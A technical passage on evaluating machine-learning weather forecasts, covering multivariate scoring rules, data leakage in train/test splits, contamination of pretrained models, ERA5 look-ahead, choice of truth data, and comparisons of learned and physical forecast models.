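The first sum runs over all pairs i and j, w_ij is the weight of a pair, and p is often 0.5. Standardised temperature and rain are both 1 on the mild, wet night, so their difference is zero. The difference is also zero in both members of ensemble A, so A scores 0. In ensemble B the difference is 2 in each member, so B scores (√2)² = 2. For the two correlated normal variables, ignoring the correlation multiplies the expected variogram score by 2.4, whereas it raised the energy score by 3%.

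However, the variogram score misses any error that shifts all the variables equally. If both members of ensemble A were 2 °C too warm and 5 mm too wet, a shift of one standard deviation in each variable, the ensemble would still score 0. The variogram score is therefore useful only alongside a measure that penalizes bias, such as CRPS.

Dodson and Dutta (2025), in *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule*, propose a score for the whole course of a forecast. They treat the variables as a path through time and describe it by its signature, a series of integrals of one variable against another that depend on the order of events. If pressure falls by one unit and then the wind rises by one, the integral of the pressure change against the wind is −1. If the wind rises first, the integral is 0, although both paths start and end at the same values. The score compares the ensemble members' signatures with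 the observed path's signature and with each other, much as the energy score uses distances to make the same comparisons.

A signature alone would miss a constant bias, so Dodson and Dutta add a fixed starting point to each path, along with the time of each value. They prove that, under certain conditions, only the true distribution of paths gets the best expected score. A small network they trained with the score beat climatology for up to 15 time steps, so the score can work for training, though climatology is an easy baseline at short lead times. The score is hard to interpret, since a bad value could come from bias, timing or the relation between variables.

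It is often simpler to score a quantity that people use and that depends on several variables, such as snowfall, wind power or heat stress. For the winter night, ensemble A gives a 0% chance of snow and ensemble B gives 50%. No snow falls, so their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25.

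## Holding out data without leakage

Every score in the previous sections assumes that the forecaster has had no access to the weather it is tested on. Leakage breaks that assumption by giving the forecaster information, through its training or its inputs, that was not available at the forecast's start time. This improves the score without improving the forecaster, and often nobody notices until the model has to predict next week's weather.

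### Dates for a ten-year record

The basic procedure is to train on the earliest years, tune on later ones and test once on the latest. Suppose a station has hourly readings from 1 January 2016 to 31 December 2025, and a network uses the previous five days of readings to forecast up to three days ahead.

| Purpose | First start time | Last start time |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 6 January 2016 | 21 December 2021 |
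| Tuning (validation) | 1 January 2022 | 21 December 2023 |
| Test | 1 January 2024 | 28 December 2025 |

Each forecast involves eight days of readings, five before the start time and three after it. Two forecasts share no readings if their start times are more than eight days apart, so the gap has to be longer than the input window plus the lead time. The gaps in the table are ten days long and come out of the training and tuning years, so the test years stay whole.

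Ten days is also long enough for the weather to change. At the April station, anomalies ten days apart have a correlation of only 0.04. A longer gap is safer where a nearby sea makes anomalies last for months. In *RainCheck*, Alve, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) left five years between the training and test data for rainfall at 35 stations in Bangladesh.

With a single split in time order, leaving out the gap does little harm. Only the first eight days of the test period, about 1% of the start times, could share readings with the data before them. The gap matters more in schemes that switch between training and test data many times.

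The test period should cover whole years because a forecaster can have skill in one season and none in another. Two years are better than one, since a single winter may be unusual.

The scaling constants, climatology and damping factors should come from the training years, like the network's weights. Once tuning is finished, the team can retrain the chosen version on 2016 to 2023, provided the baselines also use the extra years. But if the test result disappoints and the team changes the network, 2024 and 2025 have become tuning years, and the team will need to wait for new readings to run a clean test.

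### Rolling origins and blocks

A single test period may be unusually easy or hard to forecast. *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes rolling-origin evaluation, which repeats the test from successive dates and adds the test data to the training data after each round. With the ten-year record, the first round could train on 2016 to 2020 and test on 2021. An expanding window then trains on 2016 to 2021 and tests on 2022, continuing until the test year is 2025. A fixed window drops the oldest year each time, so its second round trains on 2017 to 2021. Each round needs its own tuning, using only years before its test year.

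The expanding window is usually better for a station, because ten years is not much data. A fixed window makes sense if the station has moved or changed its sensors. Alve and colleagues tested how much history next-day rain forecasts need. Their main model, a set of decision trees, had a skill of 0.057 over climatology with ten years of training data and 0.074 with the full record of about fifty years. With only five years, a simpler regression did worse than climatology.

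Blocked cross-validation uses the data more fully. It cuts the record into, say, five blocks of two years and tests on each block after training on the other four. In four of the five rounds, the training data include weather from after the test period, which no real forecaster could have.

Bergmeir and Benítez compared validation methods on stationary series and recommended blocked cross-validation for them, according to *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, 2019). A follow-up found that a version with gaps on both sides of the test block estimated errors more accurately than a single split in time order. In their own comparison, Cerqueira and colleagues agreed about stationary series, but found that repeated splits in time order gave the most accurate estimates for series whose behaviour changes over time.

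Weather anomalies are close to stationary over ten years, apart from warming and instrument changes, so blocked cross-validation with gaps is a reasonable way to tune a small model on a short record. But the final test should use the latest years.

Shorter blocks are riskier. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) had only three years of data and assigned whole calendar dates at random, with 85% for training. No forecast crossed midnight, so no test outcome was also a training outcome. But about 72% of test days would have had both neighbouring days in the training set. If anomalies fade at a steady rate, interpolating between the days on either side leaves an MSE of

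MSE = σ² (1 − ρ²) / (1 + ρ²)

At the April station, where ρ is 0.73, this gives an R-squared of 0.70 on anomalies, compared with 0.53 for damped persistence. A network that can recognise the date, directly or from the weather pattern, could get some of that advantage without any ability to forecast.

Splitting by week can be less harmful than this suggests. *SwAIther-Precip* (2026) compares two versions of a network that refines rain forecasts for Switzerland, one developed with held-out weeks and the other with held-out years. On data from 2023, which was not used to develop the weekly version, the weekly version had a CRPS of 0.533 and the yearly version 0.507. The paper concludes that the weekly split did not produce an inflated model, which is fair because the two scores are close. But the weekly version's CRPS on its own held-out weeks was 0.434, 19% lower than on 2023. Perhaps 2023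 was a harder year to forecast, but anyone who had seen only the score on the held-out weeks would have expected too much.

### The size of common leaks

Some leaks matter much more than others. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) introduced leaks one at a time into yes-or-no prediction tasks from a collection of 2,047 datasets. Roth measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

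| Leak | Average gain in AUC |
|---|---|
| Scaling and similar preparation on all the data | at most 0.005 |
| Using test data to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
| Choosing between algorithms on the test data | 0.013 |
| Ignoring time order, where the data really change over time | 0.023 |
| Choosing between settings on the test data | 0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | 0.045 |
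| Copies of test cases in the training data, at worst | over 0.07 |

Scaling made the least difference, although textbooks warn about it most. The figures don't transfer directly to weather, because most of the datasets had independent rows and half had fewer than about 1,900 rows. Consecutive weather readings are nearly identical, so the last row of the table is the most relevant to a station record.

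### Shuffled windows

Many programs cut a record into overlapping windows, shuffle them and set aside 20% for testing. With hourly start times and five days of input, consecutive windows share 119 of their 120 readings. About 96% of the test windows then have an immediate neighbour in the training set with almost the same input and outcome, which a large network can memorise.

Even without shuffling, windows can leak across the borders between training and test data. Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, trained an LSTM on four years of daily temperatures and cut the windows either before or after splitting the data. Cutting them before the split lowered the RMSE by less than 5% with a single chronological split. In ten-fold cross-validation, which has many more borders, it lowered the RMSE by 4% one day ahead and by 21% three days ahead. Runs with identical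 settings sometimes differed a lot, so these percentages are uncertain.

Shuffling data from several stations causes a different problem, because the training set then contains rain readings from other stations on the day to be forecast. Alve and colleagues used 618,650 daily records to measure the effect on forecasts of whether at least 1 mm of rain would fall the next day. The table shows the AUC of these forecasts.

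| Forecaster | Random split | Later years | Later years, unseen stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 0.847 | 0.859 | 0.854 |
| Random forest, station and date only | 0.889 | 0.835 | 0.832 |
| Random forest, with recent rain | 0.883 | 0.879 | 0.877 |

A random forest is a large set of decision trees, which can single out individual dates. On the random split, the version given only the station and the date did best, even though it had no data on current weather. On later years it did worse than climatology. The version given recent rain scored almost the same on both tests, because recent rain was a more useful predictor than the date.

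The station and year inputs reduced skill even with a split without leakage. When Alve and colleagues removed them from their main model, its skill over climatology rose from 0.074 to 0.091. They suggest the model was applying patterns from the last training years to every later year.

The clearest sign of this leak is a score that drops when the split follows time order, especially if the ranking of the models changes too. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) reports a ranking reversal among six models of a ship's fuel use. With the random split, every model had similar training and test scores, so similar scores don't prove that a test is free of leakage. A simple model may show no drop. In Stanford's Los Angeles smog example, random splitting barely changed R-squared, probably because a linear regression with a few inputs can't memorise individual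 days.

### Preparation that looks ahead

Scaling with the mean and standard deviation of the whole record is usually harmless, as Roth's figures suggest. Computing the climatology from the whole record is more harmful, because the test year's readings pull the average towards them. A forecaster that predicts anomalies and adds them to that climatology is then using some information from the test year. This leak is easy to spot because the anomalies average zero over the entire record, instead of only over the training years.

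Filling gaps in the data can leak the exact value being forecast. Suppose a thermometer reads 10 °C at 12:00, fails, and next reads 16 °C at 18:00. Linear interpolation fills in 11 °C for 13:00 and 12 °C for 14:00. A forecast issued at 14:00 for 18:00 can then reach exactly 16 °C by extending the line. This leak shows up as errors close to zero just after gaps. It is safer to fill gaps with the last reading or the climatology, and to add an input that marks the value as missing.

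Filled values shouldn't count as outcomes either. Some copies of the Bangladesh data replace missing days with zeros. Alve and colleagues found that this made 506 months with too few readings look like droughts. Those months appeared to average 29 mm of rain, when 185 mm would have been normal.

Decomposition is a more serious problem because it is common in wind forecasting. Wavelet and mode decomposition split a series into slow and fast components, which are often easier to predict separately. But a component's value at any moment depends on readings both before and after it. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) proves that one such method gives later values the same weight as earlier ones.

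A three-day moving average shows the effect. The April station's first three temperatures are 14, 15 and 16 °C, so the average centred on day 2 is 15 °C. A forecaster given this average and the first two readings can calculate the third as 3 × 15 − 14 − 15 = 16 °C. A network can easily learn this subtraction, and its forecasts will look very accurate.

Most wind speed papers that use decomposition apply it to the whole series before splitting, according to *Wind Speed Forecasting Based on Data Decomposition and Deep Learning Models* (2024). Splitting first doesn't prevent leakage if the test period is then decomposed in one piece, because each test input would still contain information from later test readings. *VMDNet* (2025) avoids this by decomposing each input window separately, using only the readings available when the forecast starts.

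You can check for all these leaks by picking a few start times, deleting every later reading, rerunning the whole preparation and comparing the inputs with the originals. If any input has changed, it contained information from the future. Running random numbers through the program is a good second check. Nobody can forecast them, so any apparent skill must come from a leak.

### Choosing the model on the test years

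If a team tries many versions of a network and reports the one with the lowest test error, part of that low error is luck. Suppose the versions are equally good and their test errors differ by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.05 °C. The best of 10 will look about 0.08 °C better than it is, and the best of 50 about 0.11 °C. Both are larger than the 0.07 °C by which the LSTM in the Jena exercise beat persistence.

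Test data leaks when a team looks at test scores before choosing a network's settings or, less obviously, the inputs, the region, the rain threshold or the lead time. Aitken, Tippett and colleagues (2026) propose in *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* that forecast providers disclose all such choices. If a provider changes the definition of an event afterwards, it should report its scores under both the old and the new definitions.

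In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on image and text tasks, with 30 random hyperparameter settings per run. Choosing the settings on the test data raised accuracy on every task, but the gain was small compared with the effect of splitting the data differently. When every model was tuned this way, the rankings barely changed.

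That is somewhat reassuring when comparing networks that were all tuned on the same test set. It doesn't help when comparing a forecaster with persistence, which has no settings to tune and so gains nothing from the leak. The experiments also drew the validation and test data from the same pool, whereas in weather forecasting they come from different years.

### Pretrained models that may know the answer

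Time-series foundation models are networks trained once on a huge collection of series from many fields. They can then forecast a new series without further training, so a station owner doesn't need a training period. But the station's record, or a neighbour's, may already be in that collection.

In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the data used by 22 time series foundation models. Of 401 datasets, only 6% had never been used to train any of the models. Overlaps are hard to find because the same dataset can have different names in different collections. One electricity dataset, for example, has three.

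A model can also learn about the test period from related series. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz, who forecast passenger numbers on the Madrid metro with a model that was not trained on metro data. The MAE was 439 when the training data on buses, trains and roads stopped before the test period, and 43% lower, at 248, when they continued through it. In Meyer and colleagues' own test, a small network forecast the S&P 500 share index during the crash of early 2020. Training on seven other countries' and US indices through 2020 lowered its error by about 12% up to the start of May, and made almost no difference afterwards.

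The best evidence on weather comes from US rain gauges. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) checked day by day that 299 stretches of rainfall data were in the training files of Chronos, a family of models from Amazon. Over the same years, Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges it had trained on than on nearby gauges that were apparently not in the files. After adjusting for how hard each gauge was to forecast, Yang and colleagues put the largest plausible advantage from training on a gauge at 5 to 6% of the model's error measure.

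They then added copies of rainfall records to the training data of six models. Exact copies made a detectable difference in five of the models after 8 to 80 exposures, and never did in the sixth. They estimate that each day of these records appeared only about once in the original Chronos training. TimesFM, a Google model, also learned from altered copies, so the result for Chronos may not hold for every model.

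These findings are consistent if the effect depends on how much of the training data resembles the test series. Nearly all of the Madrid training data did, while the rain gauges were a tiny part of a very large collection. A small network trained on a few neighbouring stations, with data running through the test year, is much more like the Madrid case, so it should be assumed to leak.

Global weather models raise the same question, because most have trained on nearly every year since 1979. In one study of winter weather, *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026), 648 of the 772 start dates fell in the training years of all three models. Testing a model in a new region, or against stations it never used, doesn't solve the problem because, as Aitken and colleagues point out, those stations measured the same atmosphere that the model trained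 on.

The damage may be small for the largest models. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026) compared the errors of GraphCast and FCN3, another global model, with those of ECMWF's physical forecast, and found no significant difference in relative error between training years and later years. The comparison with the physical forecast matters because some years are harder to predict than others. Unseen years are still the safer test, but they provide few examples of events that happen once a year. For the start of the Indian monsoon, *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) therefore tests on 1965 to 1978, before most models' training data begin, as well as on 2019 to 2024.

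### Reused test years and hand-picked datasets

A test year can become less reliable for judging models even if every team follows the rules. When many groups publish scores for the same year, they tend to keep the ideas that did well on it and drop the rest. Over time, the field tunes its models to that year's storms and heat waves.

The evidence on how much reusing a test set matters comes from image recognition. Researchers built new versions of two famous test sets years after their release, and every model scored lower on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on one of the sets. Roth takes this as a sign that years of reuse had inflated the original scores. Fregonara and colleagues attribute most of the drop to differences in the new images, and note that the models' ranking stayed almost the same. The stable ranking makes their explanation more convincing. But a year of weather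 contains far fewer independent cases than a set of thousands of images, so it is easier to fit by accident. According to *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* (2026), the risk of overfitting is likely to grow as evaluation has more influence on model development.

Choosing which datasets to report can distort a comparison even more. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets and looked for the subsets on which each method ranked highest. With four chosen datasets, the number most studies report, six of the 13 methods (46%) could be presented as the best, and ten (77%) could be placed in the top three. Informer, one of the transformers that lost to linear regression on the Weather dataset, could rank first with as many as five chosen datasets.

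A team may end up with favorable test stations by luck, for instance because it had data from four convenient ones. It is better to test on every station in a network, or to draw the stations at random before training anything.

### Testing on weather that hasn't happened yet

The surest way to keep test data out of training is to test on weather from after the model was finished. For comparisons of several models, Meyer and colleagues recommend starting the test after the latest date in any model's training data. The training data for Google's WeatherNext 3 ended on 30 June 2026, and Rasp and colleagues compared the model with ECMWF's learned ensemble from 1 July to 11 August. They warn against reading too much into small differences over six weeks, and the test covers only one season in each hemisphere.

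A live test is stricter because the forecasts must be made before the outcomes occur. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) makes this distinction for its own forecasts of the carbon intensity of electricity. Its main test used data from after the models' release, but the forecasts were made when the outcomes were already known. In that kind of test, a team could still discard a bad result and try again. A separate log stores each new forecast while most of the 96 hours it covers are still in the future.

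Several public live tests now exist. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) describes one that scores each model only on tasks issued after it joined. Another is ECMWF's AI Weather Quest, which uses weekly real-time forecasts. In November 2025, the winning team's fourth-week forecast showed a cold spell in the eastern United States in mid-December. Guan and colleagues shared the forecast at the time, and it proved correct.

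A live test has the drawback of needing a year to cover every season. The new period may also be easier or harder to predict than the old one. Yang and colleagues found that recent rainfall was easier for Chronos to predict than rainfall from 2010 to 2014, by about twice the difference they were trying to measure. The baselines therefore have to run live as well. This takes almost no effort for a single station, because a scheduled program can save the forecasts from the network, persistence and damped persistence every hour, with the time of issue.

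### New places as well as new years

A model meant for places without a weather station has to be tested at stations and in years that were both left out of its training data. Testing it on later years at the training stations would show only whether it works where it has already learned the local climate.

*Observation Assimilation Transformer* (2026) describes a simple way to hold out data for a model that estimates current weather between stations. It assigns 60% of the stations to training, 20% to validation and 20% to testing, and reserves the last 365 days for the test. In a harder experiment, the model trained without any stations in the Swiss part of the map, then estimated the weather there.

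Choosing test stations at random puts many of them close to a training station. That is a fair test if the model will fill gaps within a dense network, but too easy a test if it will serve remote valleys. *Vernier* (2026) therefore divides the map into cells of 50 by 50 km and holds out whole cells. Stations can also be linked through their inputs. *Foundation-Style Pretraining for Scalable and Transferable Distributed PV Forecasting* (2026) covers 479 solar power sites in Ningbo, China, that take their weather forecasts from 12 reference points. It picks four of those points and holds out every site that uses one of them, so no test site shares a weather forecast with a training site.

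Results can depend heavily on which stations are held out. In *PeakWeather* (2025), a Swiss dataset, even forecasts that were not fitted to the training stations had different errors on the training and held-out stations, because some places are harder to predict. Alve and colleagues dealt with this by dividing their stations into five groups and holding out each in turn.

The baseline must also be usable at the new station. A new station has no climatology of its own, so Alve and colleagues used the average of the training stations. For rainfall amounts, this lowered climatology's R-squared from 0.14 to 0.10. Persistence needs a recent reading, so it is a fair baseline at a new station only if the forecaster gets that reading too.

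## What the forecaster knew and what it is checked against

A test on unseen years can still favour a forecaster whose starting data contain observations from after the start time. Most published tests of global models have this problem, because the models start from ERA5, which contains such observations. These tests also often use ERA5 as the truth, which gives the models a second advantage over physical forecasts that start from a different analysis.

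### Nine hours of later observations

Each analysis uses observations from a window of several hours. ERA5 has two windows a day, 21 to 09 UTC and 09 to 21 UTC. Its estimate for 00 UTC therefore uses observations up to 09 UTC, which is too late for an operational analysis.

| Start time (UTC) | Latest observations in ERA5 | Latest observations in ECMWF's operational analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 9 hours later | 3 hours later |
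| 06 | 3 hours later | 3 hours later |
| 12 | 9 hours later | 3 hours later |
| 18 | 3 hours later | 3 hours later |

A 24-hour forecast started from ERA5 at 00 UTC draws on observations from the first nine hours it covers. For GraphCast, *WeatherBench 2* reports that RMSE differs by up to 5% between forecasts started at 00 and 12 UTC and those started at 06 and 18 UTC.

Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) found in *HealDA* that the longer look-ahead improved forecasts from another global model, FCN3, by the equivalent of three to six hours of lead time. HealDA is a neural network that turns observations directly into an analysis, and it can run with or without the last three hours of observations. Dropping them raised the CRPS of the subsequent forecasts by about 3%. This is the cleaner test because the time of day, the forecast model and the truth all stay the same. Sonny-ENS lost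 more when Cheon started it from ECMWF's real-time analysis, but that switch also changed the model version used to produce the analysis.

One simple remedy is to test only forecasts started at 06 and 18 UTC, as Gupta and colleagues mostly do. WeatherBench 2 uses 00 and 12 UTC because some of its key baselines exist only for those times. HRES forecasts started at 06 and 18 UTC run for less than four days, so they can't be used in a ten-day comparison.

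In WeatherBench 2, the errors of learned models relative to HRES zigzag every six hours because of ERA5's assimilation windows. A step from 00 to 06 UTC stays inside one window, so a learned model only has to imitate ECMWF's forecast model. The next step crosses into a new window, where new observations shift the analysis in ways that are harder to predict. Papers that report scores every 12 hours don't show the zigzag.

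### Why the physical forecast starts with an error

A forecast that starts from ERA5 and is checked against ERA5 has no error at lead time zero and very little in the first hours. HRES starts from the operational analysis, which differs from ERA5. In 2022 the difference in geopotential at 500 hPa was typically about 25 m²/s², according to Gupta and colleagues, or about 2.5 m in the height of that pressure level. HRES therefore has an error of about that size at lead time zero when it is checked against ERA5.

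If the difference between the analyses is unrelated to the forecast's own error, the mean squares add up:

MSE against ERA5 ≈ MSE against own analysis + D²

Here D is the root mean square difference between the two analyses. Suppose D is 0.6 °C for surface temperature. A one-day forecast with an RMSE of 0.8 °C against its own analysis has an RMSE of 1.0 °C against ERA5, 25% more. For a seven-day forecast, the RMSE rises only from 2.5 to 2.57 °C. The choice of reference analysis therefore matters most at short lead times. Surface temperature can be an exception, because WeatherBench 2 found differences at longer lead times too, probably from a bias between the two analyses.

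### Each system against its own analysis

WeatherBench 2 scores HRES against its own analysis and the ERA5-started models against ERA5, so that no model is penalized for the difference between the two. For rain, it scores every model against ERA5. The World Meteorological Organization's standard for physical models also has each centre use its own analysis.

Gupta and colleagues object that errors measured against different truths aren't comparable. At the extreme, a system whose forecasts and analyses both equalled climatology would score perfectly against its own analyses. A blurry analysis has a milder effect of the same kind. Suppose a smooth forecast has an MSE of 4 °C², of which 1 °C² comes from fine detail in the analysis that the forecast lacks. Blurring the analysis removes that part and lowers the RMSE from 2.0 to 1.7 °C without any change to the forecast.

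HealDA's analyses are smoother than ERA5 for humidity. When Gupta and colleagues used them as the truth, every system they tested, including ECMWF's physical ensemble, seemed to gain 12 to 24 hours of lead time on humidity at 700 hPa. Geopotential, which has little fine detail, showed no gain. Gupta and colleagues recommend checking all systems against one fixed truth that was not produced by a learned model.

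The objection is strong for learned analyses and weaker for the two in WeatherBench 2, which both come from physical systems. Gneiting and colleagues compared versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather started from each analysis, scoring each version against the analysis it started from. Across 30 combinations of model, variable and lead time, the largest gap in skill was 0.022 (0.843 against 0.865), and no other gap exceeded 0.018. The two analyses are therefore about equally hard to predict.

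Scoring each model against its own truth can be a stricter test of a learned model than scoring both against the same one. *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (Choi and Hong, 2026) presents a global ensemble model called Astra. When ECMWF's ensemble was scored against its own analysis, Astra had the lower CRPS in 560 of 570 combinations of variable and lead time, and all ten exceptions were in the first 24 hours. When both were scored against ERA5, Astra had the lower CRPS in every combination.

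### Both systems from the same analysis

A more direct remedy is to start the learned model from the operational analysis and score both systems against that analysis. This removes the extra look-ahead and resembles how a weather service would run the model. WeatherBench 2 encourages this approach, and Gneiting and colleagues call it the cleanest.

In *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024) adapted Microsoft's Aurora model to ECMWF's operational analyses, started it from them and scored its forecasts against them. As a small concession to HRES, they scored it against its own zero-hour forecast, which differs slightly from the official analysis. Aurora had a lower RMSE than HRES on 92% of the combinations of variable, level and lead time, by up to 24%. HRES was better on many variables at the shortest lead times.

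Under this protocol, a model trained on ERA5 receives unfamiliar inputs, but this seems to reduce its skill only slightly. WeatherBench 2 found very similar scores for the ERA5 and operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, even though Pangu-Weather had no extra training on operational data. The operational analysis also contains some of the physical model's errors, because each analysis begins with a short forecast from that model. This probably helps HRES in the first hours.

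In 2025 Gneiting and colleagues also varied the starting data and the dataset used as the truth. When ERA5 was the truth, the versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that started from ERA5 did better than those that started from the operational analysis, most clearly for GraphCast's one-day temperature forecasts. When the operational analysis was the truth, neither version was consistently better. The version started from the operational analysis benefited from matching the truth, while the ERA5 version may have benefited from its longer look-ahead. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and HRES generally ranked the same under both truths for pressure and wind, but not for temperature, so a claim that a learned model beats HRES on temperature should state both the starting data and the truth.

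A physical model can also be started from the same data as the learned model. ECMWF has run a 2016 version of its physical model from ERA5 to produce ten-day hindcasts (forecasts made afterwards for past dates). These hindcasts have the same look-ahead as a learned model that starts from ERA5, and a similar grid. If the learned model beats them, better starting data can't be the reason. But the hindcasts use an older and coarser model than HRES, so beating them doesn't show that a weather service should replace its current system.

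Many comparisons still start the models from different initial conditions. *ExtremePhysBench* (2026) compares six learned models with GFS, the US physical model. The learned models start from ERA5, while GFS starts from its own operational analysis, and the paper states that this difference remains in the comparison. A small lead over GFS under these conditions is weak evidence of the learned model's own skill.

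### Station readings as the truth

Station readings don't come from any of the competing models, and they are closer to the weather people experience. Bodnar and colleagues checked Aurora's wind and temperature forecasts at more than 13,000 stations. Aurora beat HRES at every lead time up to ten days, which is stronger evidence than the 92% figure.

WeatherBench 2 checked forecasts against ERA5 rather than stations because stations are scarce in some regions, vary in quality and may not represent the grid cell around them. A valley station can be 300 m lower than the average height of its cell, which typically makes it about 2 °C warmer. Such differences add to every forecaster's error and make real advantages look smaller. Suppose two models have MSEs of 1.0 and 1.5 °C² for the average temperature of a cell, so the better one has a skill of 0.33 relative to the other. If local effects and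 instrument errors add 1.0 °C² to both MSEs, the skill drops to 0.20.

The measured advantage of AICON, the German weather service's machine-learning model, over ICON, its physical model, depends on what the forecasts are checked against. Göcke and colleagues started both models from the same analysis. Checked against surface stations and weather balloons, AICON was somewhat more accurate for humidity, and in summer also for temperature and wind speed. Its advantage was much larger when checked against the analysis. Using the analysis avoids the errors of interpolating forecasts to an instrument's height, but the analysis also resembles AICON's training data. For someone who needs forecasts at a particular place, the smaller advantage at the stations is the safer estimate.

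A model can also train on station readings, which lets it learn local corrections that a raw physical forecast lacks. Rasp and colleagues therefore kept a random 5% of land stations out of WeatherNext 3's training. They report substantially lower errors than competing global models even at those stations. A fair comparison still requires correcting the physical model's forecasts with past station data, or at least reporting the result with and without correction.

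### What persistence may use

The simple baselines need the same care. Persistence should start from the latest reading that had arrived when the forecaster made its forecast, which isn't always the latest reading taken. If a station's readings take 20 minutes to arrive, a forecaster that predicts ten minutes beyond the last reading it received is predicting conditions from ten minutes ago. To predict conditions ten minutes from now, both the forecaster and persistence need a lead time of 30 minutes from that reading.

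Global analyses arrive much later. According to Rasp and colleagues, the newest available analysis is 6 to 12 hours old. At 14 UTC, for example, the newest one is for 06 UTC. WeatherNext 3 partly compensates for this delay by using satellite images from 13 UTC.

This delay can give a local baseline a large and legitimate advantage. Suppose that at 07 UTC someone wants the noon temperature at the April station. The newest global forecast started at 00 UTC, so its lead time is 12 hours, while damped persistence can use the 07 UTC reading, with a lead time of five hours. If anomalies fade at a steady rate, the RMSE of damped persistence is 0.35 times their standard deviation. Using the 00 UTC reading instead would raise the RMSE to 0.52 times the standard deviation, so the global forecast would be compared with a baseline almost 50% worse than the one available to the user.

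Climatology should come from the same source as the truth. An ERA5 average for a grid cell will have a constant error at a valley station, and a forecaster could gain skill just by correcting that error. WeatherBench 2 has no climatology from the operational analysis, so Gneiting and colleagues had to leave out their seasonal baseline when they used that analysis as the truth.

### When simple baselines stop being enough

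A forecaster that beats persistence and climatology has learned something, but it may still not be worth using. When a forecast better than those two is freely available, it becomes the baseline. For a global model, that is NWP at every lead time. For a station model, it is the public forecast for the town, usually from a few hours ahead onwards.

In an invented example, a station network's next-day forecasts have an MAE of 1.8 °C, compared with 2.4 °C for damped persistence and 1.2 °C for the public forecast. The network's skill is 0.25 against damped persistence and −0.50 against the public forecast. It has learned something real about the weather, but the public forecast is still the better one to use.

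The public forecast has to be a saved copy from the time of issue, because the version on a website may have changed since. It should also describe the same quantity, since a daily maximum isn't comparable with a noon reading. At short lead times, a good baseline combines the public forecast p with the latest reading:

forecast = p(t + τ) + a(τ) · [o(t) − p(t)]

This is damped persistence with the public forecast in place of the climatology. If the public forecast for 09:00 was 14 °C and the thermometer reads 16 °C, the forecast was 2 °C too cold. With a forecast of 18 °C for noon and a factor of 0.6 for a three-hour lead time, the baseline gives 18 + 0.6 × 2 = 19.2 °C. The factor comes from past errors of the public forecast and shrinks towards zero as the lead time grows. A network that takes the public forecast as an input has to beat this baseline to show that it adds anything.

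Global comparisons need a similar correction. Weather services routinely adjust the output of physical models for known errors before publishing it, and WeatherBench 2 cites improvements in CRPS of up to 20%. Learned models make some of these adjustments during training, so WeatherBench 2 suggests that comparing them with corrected physical models is fairer. Gneiting and colleagues reply that learned models might benefit from correction too. The fairest test corrects both using the same method and past data.

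### Learned and physical models in 2025 and 2026

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two Google ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with corrected NWP on temperatures over land in 2022. All the forecasts started from operational analyses. The correction for ECMWF's ensemble adjusted its mean and spread in every grid cell, using forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

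| Forecast, three days ahead | CRPS reduction against ECMWF's raw ensemble | Brier score reduction for record heat |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% |
| WeatherGen | 17% | 21% |
| ECMWF's ensemble, corrected | 14% | 14% |

Correcting the ensemble removes much of the learned models' lead in CRPS. Against the corrected ensemble, WeatherNext 2 has a skill of about 0.13 (1 − 0.75/0.86) and WeatherGen only 0.03. For record heat, the skills are about 0.12 and 0.08, so WeatherNext 2's lead is about the same as for ordinary temperatures, while WeatherGen's is larger.

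These results use the operational analysis as the truth. ERA5 contains 622,799 cases of record heat in 2022 and the operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appear in both. The next table shows how this difference affects WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records, compared with that of ECMWF's raw ensemble.

| Truth | 72 hours ahead (night over most land) | 84 hours ahead (day over most land) |
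|---|---|---|
| Operational analysis | 24% better | Better |
| ERA5 | Worse | Better |
| 5,778 stations | 10% better | 19% better |

Most of the learned models' deficit against ERA5 comes from record events that appear only in the operational analysis. The models gave these events high probabilities, which count as false alarms when checked against ERA5. An earlier Google model trained only on ERA5 showed the opposite pattern, beating ECMWF's ensemble against ERA5 and losing to it against the operational analysis. A learned model thus reproduces the peculiarities of its training data and scores better when it is checked against data that share them. The station results are the best guide here, and at 72 hours they show a smaller advantage for the learned models than the operational analysis does. They cover one variable in one year, and ECMWF has since refined its ensemble's grid.

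Learned ensembles also do well on extremes in other recent studies. In *Beyond the record*, they outperform leading physical systems for most variables and lead times, even when conditions exceed local historical records. Choi and Hong checked storm tracks against the official record of 106 tropical cyclones in 2020. Five days ahead, the average position in Astra's ensemble was 146 km closer to the recorded position than the average in ECMWF's.

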